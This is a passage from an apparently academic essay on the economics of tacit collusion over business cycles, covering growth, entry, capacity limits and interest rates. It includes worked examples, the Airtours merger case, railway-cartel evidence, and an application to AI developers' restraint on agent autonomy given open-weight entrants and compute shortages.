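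The model needs both fixed costs and risk aversion to produce this result. When the sellers split the monopoly output equally, a seller can raise its revenue by one-eighth by cheating, whether demand is strong or weak. Without fixed costs, its profit also rises by one-eighth. Risk aversion makes every gain feel smaller, but the temptation to cheat is still greatest in a boom. Fixed costs without risk aversion don't change the gain from cheating, since the seller pays them whether it cheats or not.

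Together they make collusion more likely to break down in a slump. In one of Bernhardt and Rastad's numerical examples, each seller has a fixed cost of 0.111 per period. When demand is at its lowest, a seller earns revenue of 0.125 by cooperating and 0.141 by cheating. After the fixed cost, its profit is 0.014 if it cooperates and 0.030 if it cheats, so cheating more than doubles its profit. When demand is five times as strong and revenue is 25 times as large, the fixed cost hardly matters, and cheating raises profit by only 13%.

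With α at one-third, the temptation to cheat is U-shaped in demand. Measured in the value the sellers place on profit, it is 0.069 at the lowest demand, 0.036 when demand is about 1.6 times as strong, and 0.060 when demand is five times as strong. Sellers with an intermediate level of patience can therefore sustain the monopoly output only when demand is neither very low nor very high. Bernhardt and Rastad also show that the temptation rises faster as demand falls below the level where the temptation is smallest than as demand rises above that level.

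Higher fixed costs can strengthen the agreement in a boom. They make permanent competition worse for firms, so the punishment is harsher, and this can outweigh the greater temptation to cheat. In Bernhardt and Rastad's simulations with evenly spread demand shocks, higher fixed costs or greater risk aversion made collusion harder in slumps but easier in strong booms.

This danger depends on the level of demand, not on its direction. Because the shocks are i.i.d., a seller in a slump expects demand to improve on average, so its future-to-present ratio is high. Haltiwanger and Harrington's firms care only about discounted profit, so their agreement would be most secure in such a slump. But a seller that can barely cover its costs doesn't value every dollar of profit equally, so its agreement may be in danger even when the ratio is high.

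This mechanism depends heavily on Bernhardt and Rastad's assumption that sellers cannot save or borrow. A country with large reserves, or a firm with easy access to credit, could get through a bad year without cheating, so the mechanism should matter most for sellers who are short of cash. A dislike of low profits can also encourage restraint. Turner (2025), in *Cartel Formation under Manager Loss Aversion*, observes that cartels often form after demand falls, costs rise or a new competitor enters. In his model, managers who are especially averse to losses can respond to worse conditions by colluding, and may sustain higher prices than they otherwise could.

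## What happens when demand is expected to keep growing, but not for ever?

Rotemberg and Saloner found restraint weakest when demand is high, and Haltiwanger and Harrington found it weakest when demand is about to fall. Fabra points out in a footnote that the two results are compatible, because when shocks are i.i.d., firms expect unusually high demand to fall. Part of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "boom", which some economists use for high demand and others for rising demand.

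In both models, restraint is weakest when the future-to-present ratio is lowest. In *Endogenous Firm Competition and the Cyclicality of Markups* (Afrouzi, 2016), two firms punish a cheat for one period only, so nothing beyond the next period matters. If demand rises by the same percentage in this period and the next, the firms can sustain the same margin as before. A boom raises the margin only if demand rises by a larger percentage in the next period than in this one.

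Afrouzi thinks economists came to associate collusion with low margins in booms because of their business-cycle models. In the classic versions, output starts falling back towards normal as soon as a shock has raised it, so every boom comes with an expected decline. In measured responses, output often keeps rising for a while before it falls. When he allows for this pattern, margins rise for as long as output is rising, even during a boom.

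Persistent booms do not always sustain the agreement, though. Kandori (1991), in *Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms*, re-examined Rotemberg and Saloner's model with shocks correlated over time, so high demand today makes high demand tomorrow more likely. Prices still fall in booms if the discount factor and the number of firms satisfy a certain relationship.

A borderline case of our own shows why those two numbers matter. Three firms with a discount factor δ of exactly two-thirds can just sustain a constant profit, since its future-to-present ratio is 2. They cannot earn more in good periods than in bad ones, because in the best period future profits would then be worth less than twice the current profit, and a firm would cheat. If demand fluctuates between fixed limits, the firms can earn only the slump profit in every period, however long the booms last, so their margin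 shrinks when the number of buyers rises. Three firms can benefit from a persistent boom only if their discount factor is above two-thirds.

### Steady growth

Now let demand grow without fluctuating. The growth factor *g* is next period's demand divided by this period's, so a *g* of 1.5 means growth of 50%. If industry profit grows at the same rate, the future-to-present ratio is

$$\delta g+(\delta g)^2+(\delta g)^3+\dots=\frac{\delta g}{1-\delta g},$$

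provided that δ*g* is below 1. With *n* price-setting firms, the ratio must be at least *n*−1, which simplifies to

$$\delta g\;\ge\;1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

This is the condition for a constant market with δ replaced by δ*g*. A firm weighing next year's profit multiplies it by *g* because the market will be larger and by δ because the money comes later. Only the product δ*g* affects its decision, so faster growth has the same effect as more patience. For example, growth of 10% a year exactly offsets an interest rate of 10%.

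With δ at 0.75, up to four firms can sustain restraint in a market of constant size. The limit rises to five firms if the market grows by 10% per period, ten if it grows by 20%, and forty if it grows by 30%. If the market shrinks by 20% per period, the limit falls to two.

The condition does not depend on today's level of demand. In a steadily growing market, demand and the gain from cheating reach a new high every period, but the agreement is no weaker than at the start, because the future profits that cheating would put at risk have grown in proportion.

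The same arithmetic applies when firms make promises to their customers rather than to one another, but growth then helps keep prices low instead of high. In Bagwell's *Countercyclical Pricing in Customer Markets*, buyers choose a seller before they see its current price. Each seller is tempted to overcharge the customers who have already come to it, but they can punish it by never returning. Faster growth makes a good reputation more valuable, so sellers are willing to keep prices lower.

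The condition takes the number of firms as given, although a growing market may attract new ones. It also breaks down when δ*g* reaches 1, which happens at 25% growth if δ is 0.8. Each future period is then worth at least as much today as the one before it, so the sum of their values has no limit, and the condition implausibly implies that any number of firms could sustain restraint.

Growth that fast cannot continue indefinitely. A market worth $10 billion a year that doubled annually would exceed the world economy's present output in about 14 years. Bagwell avoids the problem by assuming that δ*g* is below 1. In a market growing too fast for that assumption to hold, the outcome depends on how the firms expect the growth to end.

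### Fast and slow phases

Fast growth may give way to slow growth and later return. *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) models a market that alternates at random between the two, and Bagwell's later article on customer markets uses the same process. In each period, a fast phase ends with probability ρ and a slow phase with probability λ, so fast phases last 1/ρ periods on average and slow phases last 1/λ.

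Firms in this market care whether fast growth today makes fast growth tomorrow more likely. It does if 1−λ−ρ is positive, which is the case when phases tend to last. Bagwell and Staiger found that the highest prices the firms can sustain are then at least as high in fast phases as in slow ones. If 1−λ−ρ is negative, slow growth is more likely after a fast period than after a slow one, and the price pattern reverses. If the firms are patient enough, they charge the monopoly price in both phases. Bagwell considers the positive case more realistic, citing James Hamilton's estimates for the growth of the American economy.

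As our own illustration, suppose four firms have a δ of 0.75 and their market grows by 20% a year in fast phases and shrinks by 20% a year in slow ones. No buyer will pay more than 1 above cost. If both phases last four years on average, the ratio at the monopoly price is 3.83 in a fast phase and 2.79 in a slow one. Four firms need a ratio of at least 3, so they can charge the full margin of 1 only in fast phases. In slow phases they have to reduce it to 0.88. The margin depends on the phase, not the size of the market, so it is 0.88 in a slow year whether there are a million buyers or ten million.

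| Average length of fast phase | Average length of slow phase | Margin in fast phase | Margin in slow phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 years | 1 | 0.99 |
| 4 years | 4 years | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 years | 4 years | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 years | 5 years | 1 | 0.74 |

Bagwell and Staiger found that prices vary more between phases when fast phases are shorter or slow phases are longer. The table shows the same pattern. In a slow phase, much of what a firm would lose by cheating is its share of the next period of growth. If that growth will be brief or is far off, the firms have less to lose and must lower their price. In the third row, the ratio in the fast phase is exactly 3, so the firms can only just sustain their price in that phase too. If fast phases were any shorter, the four firms could not sustain any restraint in either phase.

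Bagwell and Staiger also added temporary demand shocks to these longer phases and interpreted Rotemberg and Saloner's result as being about such shocks. A burst of orders that everyone expects to pass weakens an agreement, while the start of a long expansion strengthens it. An observer may not be able to tell the two apart from sales figures alone, since both begin with a jump in demand.

### When everyone knows the date

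Fast growth always returns in Bagwell and Staiger's market, but a new product usually takes off only once. Suppose, again as our own illustration, that δ is 0.8 and that demand doubles every year for three years and then stays constant. Everyone knows this from the start. Industry profit at the monopoly price runs 1, 2, 4, 8 and then remains at 8. Seen from the first year, the future is worth

$$0.8(2)+0.64(4)+\frac{0.512(8)}{1-0.8}=24.64.$$

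With current profit at 1, the ratio is about 24.6, which seems to be enough for 25 firms.

| Date | Industry profit | Future-to-present ratio | Firms the ratio seems to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 24.6 | 25 |
| After one year | 2 | 14.4 | 15 |
| After two years | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| After three years and later | 8 | 4 | 5 |

The ratio includes profits that the firms will earn only if restraint lasts. With six firms, restraint fails once demand is constant, because they need a ratio of 5 and have only 4. A lower price would not help, since the level of profit cancels out when demand is constant. The six firms therefore earn nothing from the fourth year on.

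Each firm knows this in the third year. Cheating then costs it no future profit, so all the firms cheat, even though the market is about to double. They therefore have no future profit to lose by cheating in the second year either, and the same is then true in the first. The high ratio at the start doesn't raise the limit, which is five firms, as it would have been without any growth.

The same backward induction destroys cooperation in a game with a known last round. Here the firms go on meeting for ever, but cooperation still fails if they foresee a date after which they will be unable to cooperate.

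With five firms, growth makes the agreement more stable in the early years. A firm that cheats in the first year gains 0.8 but loses future profits worth 4.93, about six times as much, so the agreement could survive slow detection or some doubt about whether the other firms would punish cheating. By the fourth year, the gain from cheating exactly equals the loss, leaving no margin for either.

The unravelling depends on firms being certain that restraint will fail. If the six firms expected one of them to leave the market by the time growth ended, without knowing which, they could expect restraint to survive among the remaining five, and so could maintain it during the growth years too. Real firms might also maintain restraint until growth was fairly close to ending, as people do in experiments of fixed length, despite the incentives in this model.

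### When nobody knows the date

Firms seldom know when growth will stop. Suppose that in every period there is a chance *h*, the hazard, that growth ends before the next period. Suppose also that when growth ends, restraint ends too and the firms earn nothing afterwards. This could happen because a new technology replaces the product, or because the market has too many firms to sustain restraint once it stops growing.

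A firm now multiplies next period's profit by 1−*h* as well, since it will earn that profit only if growth continues. The condition becomes

$$\delta(1-h)g\;\ge\;1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

Take a δ of 0.8 and growth of 50% per period.

| Hazard *h* | Average time until growth ends | δ(1−*h*)*g* | Most firms that can sustain restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 periods | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 4 periods | 0.90 | 10 |
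| 0.33 (one-third) | 3 periods | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 2 periods | 0.60 | 2 |

At a hazard of 0.25, ten firms can keep an agreement that they know will eventually collapse. They could not do so if the date of the collapse were fixed, even many years away. When the date is uncertain, a firm never knows that it has no future profits from the agreement left to lose, so backward induction cannot start.

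The maximum number of firms is very sensitive to the hazard. Doubling the hazard from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces the limit from ten firms to two, fewer than the five that the same δ would support in a permanent market without growth. Growth helps on balance only if (1−*h*)*g* is above 1, so the hazard must be below one-third at 50% growth and below one-half at 100% growth. Firms may find restraint harder in a booming market that they expect to last only another year or two than in a dull but permanent one.

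How much harder restraint becomes depends on what follows the growth. If demand levels off, up to five firms with a δ of 0.8 can continue their restraint, so they have more to lose than the formula includes. At a hazard of 0.5, their future-to-present ratio during the growth phase is 6.5 instead of 1.5, and five firms need only 4. The limit of two firms applies when the end of growth also ends the profits from restraint.

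A constant hazard is a simplification. At 50% growth and a hazard below one-sixth, δ(1−*h*)*g* is above 1 and the sum again has no limit. No market can grow by half every year indefinitely, so the hazard must rise at some point as the market fills up. Suppose the hazard is 0.25 now and everyone knows it will rise to 0.5 in five years and stay there. Three firms could not sustain restraint after the rise, so they would cheat just before it. The agreement would then unravel back to the present, as it does when firms know the date on which growth will end. Uncertainty about when growth will end protects the agreement only if the firms are also unsure when the prospects for growth will worsen.

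### When interest rates move as well

So far the discount factor has been a fixed number, but it changes with interest rates. Dal Bó (2002), in *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations*, kept demand constant and let δ vary. In his model, chance determines δ afresh in each period, and the firms see it before they set their prices. If the average value of δ is *m* and the firms expect an average industry profit of *E*, they can sustain a profit of π today only if

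$$(n-1)\,\pi\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{1-m}\,E.$$

The firms weight the future as a whole by today's δ, but what that future is worth when it arrives depends on the average, *m*. If *m* is below 1−1/*n*, the firms cannot sustain any restraint, even in periods when δ is high. If *m* is somewhat above that level, they may charge the monopoly price when δ is high but have to accept a lower price when it is low.

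More surprisingly, Dal Bó finds that volatility in δ hurts collusion even if the average δ stays the same. A high δ cannot push profit above the monopoly level, but a low δ can push it below, so periods of high δ do not make up for periods of low δ. The lower average profit then weakens the punishment in every period.

The effect can outweigh a difference in average patience. Dal Bó compares two pairs of firms. The first pair's δ is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 0.55, and they can always charge the monopoly price. The second pair's δ ranges from 0.1 to 1. Its average is higher, at 0.55 instead of 0.525, but by his formula these firms can charge the monopoly price only when δ is above about 0.58, and they earn about 78% of the monopoly profit on average.

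Patience is simpler to analyse than demand in one respect, because a high δ helps collusion whenever it occurs. Dal Bó therefore expects his main results to hold even if interest rates are correlated over time.

Some evidence suggests that interest rates matter to real cartels. Khan and Strathearn (2018), in *Collusion and Antitrust Filings over the Business Cycle*, cite work by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, who found that American cartels did not last as long when real interest rates were higher.

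Afrouzi objects to studying demand and discounting separately, since both depend on the state of the economy and tend to move together. An expansion that raises expected demand may also raise interest rates, which can offset part of the effect of higher demand on collusion. In our example with 50% growth and a hazard of 0.25, a δ of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 25% per period and supports collusion among up to ten firms. With the same growth, a lasting interest rate of 30% lowers the limit to seven firms, and a rate of 50% lowers it to four.

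Dal Bó includes the risk that a product becomes obsolete in the discount factor, and this risk is similar to the hazard *h*. His result on volatility suggests that if news keeps changing firms' view of how long a new market will last, those changes can themselves weaken collusion, even when the firms are right about the hazard on average.

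## What if growth attracts new firms or outruns capacity?

Growth makes collusion easier to sustain as long as the number of firms stays fixed and each firm could serve the whole market. Rapid growth tends to break both conditions, because profits attract new firms and existing ones run out of plant, staff or computers.

### A rival on the way

Vasconcelos, in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* (2008), studied two firms that know a third may enter their market. The third firm chooses when to enter and pays a one-off cost to do so. Demand grows each period by a constant factor *g*, which Vasconcelos writes as μ. The firms choose how much to produce, and if any firm cheats, they all return to Cournot competition permanently. Once the third firm enters, the other two give it an equal share of the cartel's profit. Vasconcelos thinks this is more realistic than fighting the entrant, partly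 because an excluded firm could report the cartel to the authorities.

The table shows what each firm earns per period in a market where a monopolist would earn 100.

| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's profit if all collude | 50 | 33.3 |
| Profit of a firm that cheats | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Each firm's profit if all compete | 44.4 | 25 |

Without entry, growth helps in the usual way. Firms can hold the monopoly output if

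$$\delta g\;\ge\;\frac{(n+1)^2}{n^2+6n+1},$$

which is 0.53 for two firms and 0.57 for three.

Entry changes a firm's decision about whether to cheat, because cheating also delays the newcomer's arrival. While the newcomer waits, it earns interest on the money it would spend to enter, so it enters once a period's profit covers a period's interest. For the same market size, it expects a profit of 33.3 per period if it will join a cartel but only 25 if it will face competition. After a price war it therefore waits until the market is a third larger than it would need to be if the newcomer expected to join a cartel. At 10% annual growth, that adds about three years.

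In our own example, two firms have a δ of 0.75, their market grows by 10% a year, and it is the last year before the newcomer is due. A firm that keeps to the agreement expects a third of the monopoly profit in every later year, which is worth 157 today. A firm that cheats gets three years of competition against one rival, at 44.4 a year before growth, and then competition against two, together worth 158. The punishment is therefore worth slightly more than keeping to the agreement, even before counting the 6.3 that the firm gains by cheating now. A milder agreement would not help, because the firms would still have nothing to lose by breaking it. Both firms can foresee this, so neither restrains its output in any earlier year. Yet δ*g* is 0.825, so once the third firm has arrived, all three could comfortably sustain the monopoly output.

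For the two incumbents, the newcomer's arrival is like the expected downturn in Haltiwanger and Harrington's model. The market grows by 10%, but each incumbent's share falls from a half to a third, so its own profit is about to drop.

Faster growth shortens the delay, because the market takes less time to grow by a third. The next table, also our own calculation, gives the lowest δ at which the firms can hold the full monopoly output.

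| Growth per year | Usual delay to entry after cheating | Lowest δ after entry | Lowest δ before entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 years | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 3 years | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 2 years | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 1 year | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Vasconcelos likewise finds that when growth is fast enough, the firms can collude fully both before and after entry. But in his numerical example, collusion before entry fails in a larger range of cases than these figures suggest. In his condition, he measures the newcomer's waiting time from the date of the cheating, which makes the delay longer than under his entry rule, where he measures it from the start of the market.

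### Why the form of punishment matters

The result depends on a punishment that still leaves the cheating firm with a reasonable profit. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* (Correia-da-Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos, 2014) keeps the same market but lets the firms use the harshest credible punishment. After a firm cheats, the firms flood the market until the price is zero and also waste money, for instance on useless advertising. If every firm takes part, they return to the monopoly output in the next period; otherwise, the punishment starts again. The firms waste just enough to cancel the profit from returning to collusion, so a firm that cheats earns nothing overall from then on.

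A firm that cheats can still delay the newcomer this way, but the punishment cancels whatever it gains from the delay. The firm therefore weighs only the one-period gain from cheating against the whole future value of the agreement. Before entry, it compares 56.3 once from cheating with 50 now and 33.3 a year afterwards from colluding, and it keeps to the agreement if δ*g* is at least 3/19, or about 0.16. After entry, it compares 44.4 once with 33.3 a year, so δ*g* must be at least 1/4. Collusion is now easier before entry than after it, as one would expect with fewer firms.

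Price-setting firms don't need such elaborate punishments, because ordinary competition already leaves them with no profit. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues find that, to collude, the firms need a δ*g* of at least 0.6 just before a third firm enters and 0.67 afterwards. Two price-setting firms that expect no entry need only 0.5. The prospect of entry therefore weakens their agreement too, but only because they will have to share the profits from collusion with the entrant.

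The dispute depends on whether firms earn more by competing with one rival than by colluding with two, and on whether punishment is harsher than ordinary competition. Vasconcelos assumed that it is not, partly because a return to ordinary competition is simple to calculate and easy for firms to understand. He notes that the harshest punishment is very difficult to derive for a growing market, since it would change with demand and the number of firms. Evidence on real cartels gives limited support to the assumption of harsher punishment. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues cite a study of international cartels by Levenstein and Suslow, in which a third of the cartels compensated members whose sales fell short of their allotted share, and those that retaliated against cheating were more likely to break up.

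Firms may also decline to collude when they could. A newcomer enters sooner if it expects to be included in the agreement, so under some conditions two incumbents earn more over time by competing and keeping the market to themselves for longer. They would earn even more by treating entry as a breach of their agreement and punishing it. The newcomer would stay away only if it believed the threat, and once it had entered, the incumbents would usually rather share the market with it than fight. Some cartels have fought newcomers anyway. British shipping cartels in the late nineteenth century tended to attack newcomers that had little money or experience and to admit strong ones. In the 1990s, members of a European cartel in heating pipes boycotted the customers and suppliers of an outsider called Powerpipe and hired away its key staff.

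Correia-da-Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos (2015), in *Sustaining collusion in markets with entry driven by balanced growth*, allowed the growth rate to change over time. They found that collusion need not become steadily easier or harder to sustain as growth increases. When growth is slow, no firm enters and the two incumbents can collude. When growth is fast, a new firm enters whatever the incumbents do, so cheating can't keep it out and collusion may again hold. At growth rates in between, ending the collusion would keep the new firm out for good, so incumbents that compete by setting output prefer to end it.

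### The package-holiday case

Competition authorities have often treated growth as a reason not to worry about collusion, which is the opposite of the textbook result. Capuano (2002), in *Demand Growth, Entry and Collusion Sustainability*, lists several mergers in which the European Commission took this view, including France Télécom's purchase of Orange. He objects that the Commission implicitly assumed new firms would enter, sometimes without good reason. The Commission was also inconsistent, since in one case it thought falling demand would encourage firms to compete on price.

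In the best-known dispute, the British tour operator Airtours tried to buy its competitor First Choice in 1999. The Commission blocked the purchase because it would have left three large operators with about 83% of the British market for short-haul package holidays, and the Commission feared that they would tacitly limit the number of holidays they offered. It listed low demand growth among the features that made this likely.

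In *Airtours plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's decision. The Commission had based its view of past growth on one page of a consultant's study, and had described average growth of 3.7% a year as "quite low". The consultant had not called it low on that page, and had stressed how much the market had grown over 20 years. According to other figures, British holidays abroad rose from 21 million in 1989 to 29.25 million in 1998.

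The judges discussed entry at much greater length. The Commission had argued that small operators could never grow large enough to challenge the big three. The Court of First Instance replied that the relevant question was whether hundreds of small operators together could make up for holidays that the big three withheld. In 1996 the three largest operators had cut or frozen their capacity, while Virgin Holidays expanded by 28% and Direct Holidays by 68%. Small firms could rent aircraft seats and hotel beds, including any that the big three gave up.

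According to *Case T-342/99 Airtours v. Commission*, a note in the *Columbia Journal of European Law*, this was the first time a Community court had overturned a merger ban. Vasconcelos offers his model as a possible rationale for the court's view of growth. The model fits the case only loosely, because the judges never discussed a cartel member cheating to delay a newcomer. They seem to have accepted the Commission's assumption that low growth favours coordination and disputed only the facts. They also found that the Commission had erred about volatile demand and about how well the operators could observe one another. The case is better evidence that outsiders can defeat a restraint than that growth alone does.

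### When firms cannot serve everyone

Tour operators set their capacity about 18 months before a season, so in a good summer none of them could have taken all its rivals' customers, however low its prices. *Collusive Pricing with Capacity Constraints in the Presence of Demand Uncertainty* (Staiger and Wolak, 1992) added capacity limits to Rotemberg and Saloner's model. In a strong boom, a firm that cheats gains little because it has little room for extra customers. In a slump, every firm has idle capacity and could take many of its rivals' customers. The paper therefore supported the old view that weak demand breaks up collusion. When there is a little idle capacity, the firms all lower their prices together and their market shares stay stable, but when there is a lot, they undercut one another and their shares fluctuate.

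They kept that model's independent demand shocks. Fabra modeled firms that can foresee the demand cycle, and pointed out that capacity also limits punishment. Rivals at full capacity cannot cut prices to take customers from a firm that cheated, so that firm keeps earning good profits during the price war. Firms that expect a boom therefore have less to fear from retaliation.

Knittel and Lepore give formulas for a simple case with two firms. Suppose each firm can make at most 2 units, production costs nothing, and the number of units buyers want is *a* minus the price, where *a* measures the strength of demand.

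| Strength of demand *a* | Units a monopolist would sell | Gain from cheating once | Loss from one period of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Cheating is most tempting when demand is 4, because one firm then has exactly enough capacity to serve the whole market at the monopoly price. When demand is 8, both firms sell everything they can make. Neither gains by cheating, and a price war would not lower the price, so the firms earn the same profit whether they collude or compete.

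Now let demand run 4, 6, 8, 6 and repeat, with a δ of 0.7 (our own illustration again). A firm gains 1.5 by cheating when demand is 6, whether demand is on the way up or down. On the way down, punishment hurts in the next period, and the future loss is worth 1.40. On the way up, punishment does nothing in the next period, and the future loss is worth only 0.93. Collusion is weakest at the trough, which was the safest date in the cycle without capacity limits. A firm that cheats there gains 2 and loses 1.00.

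Fabra proved that this reversal is general. Collusion is hardest to sustain when demand is about to rise if capacity is below some threshold, and when demand is about to fall if capacity is above it. Capacity has to be fairly tight for the reversal to occur. In Fabra's numerical examples, the threshold for each firm's capacity was between 45% and 81% of what a monopolist would sell at the peak, depending on the shape of demand.

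Those firms cannot choose their capacity. In Knittel and Lepore's model, firms build capacity at the start, knowing how demand will move, and the outcome depends on what capacity costs. If capacity is cheap, firms build more than they need so that they can threaten a ruinous price war. Prices at a given level of demand are then generally higher when demand is rising, as in Haltiwanger and Harrington. If capacity is expensive, firms build little, and prices at a given level of demand are generally lower when demand is rising. The same patterns hold if firms can expand later, as long as expansion takes long enough and has a fixed cost.

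### Open-weight models as newcomers

In the market for AI agents, the newcomers include open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run and modify. The strongest are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Western companies release open-weight models too. Mistral, a French developer, published one with a trillion parameters in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo in December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost.

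Vasconcelos's result about delayed entry probably matters least here, because it requires a newcomer that would stay away if the established firms broke their agreement. Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, which is a reason to release it whether or not closed developers limit their agents' autonomy. If cheating can't delay the newcomer, restraint is easier before entry than afterwards, and entry weakens it in the usual way, by leaving each firm less profit to protect.

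A newcomer that never joins the restraint is a more serious problem. Anyone who downloads a model can build an agent on it and decide how much the agent may do without asking. Vasconcelos considered two colluding firms and an outsider that produces whatever is most profitable for it. The two earned no more than they would have if all three had competed, so they had no reason to collude. Differences in cost make it harder to bring such an outsider in. Brandao, Pinho and Vasconcelos (2013), in *Asymmetric collusion with growing demand*, found that collusion cannot last without side-payments if the newcomer's efficiency is very different from that of the established firms. Ergo's low cost makes that result relevant, although a cheaper and weaker model is not the same as a more efficient producer of an identical good.

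Under the test from the Airtours case, open-weight developers need only supply, between them, the customers who want more autonomy than the leaders will sell, even if their models are not as good as the leaders'. Ergo's score suggests that they can do this for simpler work. The leaders still have business to protect in tasks that only the best models can finish, but they will have less of it if open-weight models catch up.

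### Are AI companies short of computers?

An agent needs computing power for every step it takes, so a developer without spare capacity can't serve all the customers it might win. Anthropic's accounts suggest its capacity has been tight. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports that revenue still grew by about 47% in three months, and that the company blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Local opposition may slow the construction of data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry's side lost nearly all of 41 local votes in the United States.

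These figures don't show a fixed limit, because Anthropic could get more computing power by paying more. That situation is closer to the rising marginal cost that Rotemberg and Saloner considered. A developer can also shift computing power from research to serving customers, or give paying users priority over free ones. It could then offer a more autonomous agent to its most profitable customers first and still gain a good deal from defecting.

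To the extent that the shortage binds, Staiger and Wolak's result suggests that developers have less to gain by undercutting rivals now. Fabra's suggests that they also have less to fear from retaliation, because rivals who are short of computers can't win the customers back quickly. If everyone expects the shortage to last while demand grows, the weaker threat of retaliation undermines restraint during growth that would otherwise support it. Knittel and Lepore's expensive-capacity case also suggests weaker restraint during growth, since computing power is costly and slow to add.

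The new data centres could change this. If they open and demand has kept pace, developers will be able to take one another's customers and to retaliate, and restraint will again depend on how much further growth they expect. If demand falls short, developers will have idle computers, which is when Staiger and Wolak expect agreements to break down. In *Cartel Formation with Endogenous Capacity and Demand Uncertainty*, Paha mentions a precedent in the peroxide industry, where firms built capacity for an increase in demand that never came.

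## Do real and laboratory markets behave as the models say?

Firms don't publish what they would gain by cheating their rivals, so economists who test these models have to infer from prices, sales and rough measures of cost when collusion weakened. Rotemberg and Saloner tested the old belief that collusion weakens in recessions against Scherer's three examples, rayon, steel and cement, and found little support in the first two. The evidence for rayon was mainly that its price fell during the Great Depression, when most prices were falling. By Scherer's own account, steelmakers had mostly avoided price-cutting outside the Depression, even between 1958 and 1962, when they used less than 65% of their capacity.

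### Cement and cars

Rotemberg and Saloner compared the yearly growth of real cement prices in the United States with the growth of gross national product (GNP) from 1947 to 1981. To their surprise, cement prices were strongly countercyclical. When GNP grew one percentage point faster, the real price of cement grew between 0.44 and 0.88 points more slowly. The smaller estimates come from comparing cement prices with producer prices in general, and GNP growth then explains only 10% to 15% of the yearly variation. When cement prices are compared with the prices of construction materials, the estimates are about twice as large and GNP growth explains about half of the variation. The real price of cement rose in the recession years 1954 and 1958 and fell in 1955 and 1959.

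Demand for cement does follow the economy, since growth in cement output had a correlation of 0.69 with GNP growth. But the regressions leave out production costs and capacity, so they cannot show what happened to margins. The same pattern would appear if cement makers never changed their prices, because the prices of other goods usually rise faster in a boom. That would fit the larger effect relative to construction materials, whose prices probably respond most to a surge in building.

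The American car industry had something closer to an actual price war in 1955. Car production rose by 45% that year and fell by 44% the next. The economist Timothy Bresnahan fitted two models of car pricing to the years 1954 to 1956, one in which the manufacturers compete and one in which they maximise their joint profit. The competitive model fitted 1955, and the collusive model fitted 1954 and 1956. Rotemberg and Saloner counted the episode in favour of their theory because the competitive year was also a boom year. GNP grew by 7% in 1955, after falling by 1% in 1954, and grew by 2% in 1956.

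The evidence fits Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory equally well. Sales hit a record and then fell 44%, so the record year was the peak of a cycle. If the manufacturers saw the fall coming, they had little future profit to protect. Three years of data from one industry aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### The railway cartel

Economists have tested these theories most thoroughly on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, when American cartels were still legal. Ellison (2022) describes how it worked in another of his MIT lectures. The railways hired a consultant, Albert Fink, who announced the official rate each week and paid workers to count the loaded wagons leaving Chicago. Each railway therefore knew how much its rivals carried, but not whether they had given customers secret discounts. Demand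 for rail transport rose for several months each year, when ice closed the cheaper shipping route on the Great Lakes.

Robert Porter suspected that the cartel's price wars might have been the trigger mechanism he and Edward Green had described, working as intended, rather than failures. He used 328 weeks of prices and shipments to estimate which weeks belonged to a price war, but did not find that the wars followed unexpectedly weak demand. Rotemberg and Saloner combined his results with figures on harvests and ice, and argued that the wars came when demand was strong.

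The table combines their figures with a count of peaceful weeks from *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013). The count is based on newspaper reports from the time.

| Year | Porter's index of breakdown | Weeks without a reported price war | Share of Chicago wheat sent by rail | Days the lakes were closed, April to December | National grain crop (1880 = 100) |
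|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 52 | 22% | 35 | 100 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 15 | 50% | 69 | 76 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 48 | 14% | 35 | 100 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 47 | 27% | 58 | 97 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 22 | 34% | 58 | 110 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 12 | 49% | 61 | 111 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 7 (of the first 16) | 17% | 50 | 105 |

The worst breakdowns came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the same years that the railways carried the most wheat. Low prices attract traffic, so heavy shipments alone are weak evidence that high demand caused the breakdowns. Rotemberg and Saloner therefore looked at lake ice and the harvest, which affected demand but were outside the railways' control. Ice closed the lakes longest in 1881 and 1885. The closures of 1883 and 1884 were equally long, but only 1884 had a price war. Rotemberg and Saloner attribute the difference to the harvest, which was 12% smaller in 1883.

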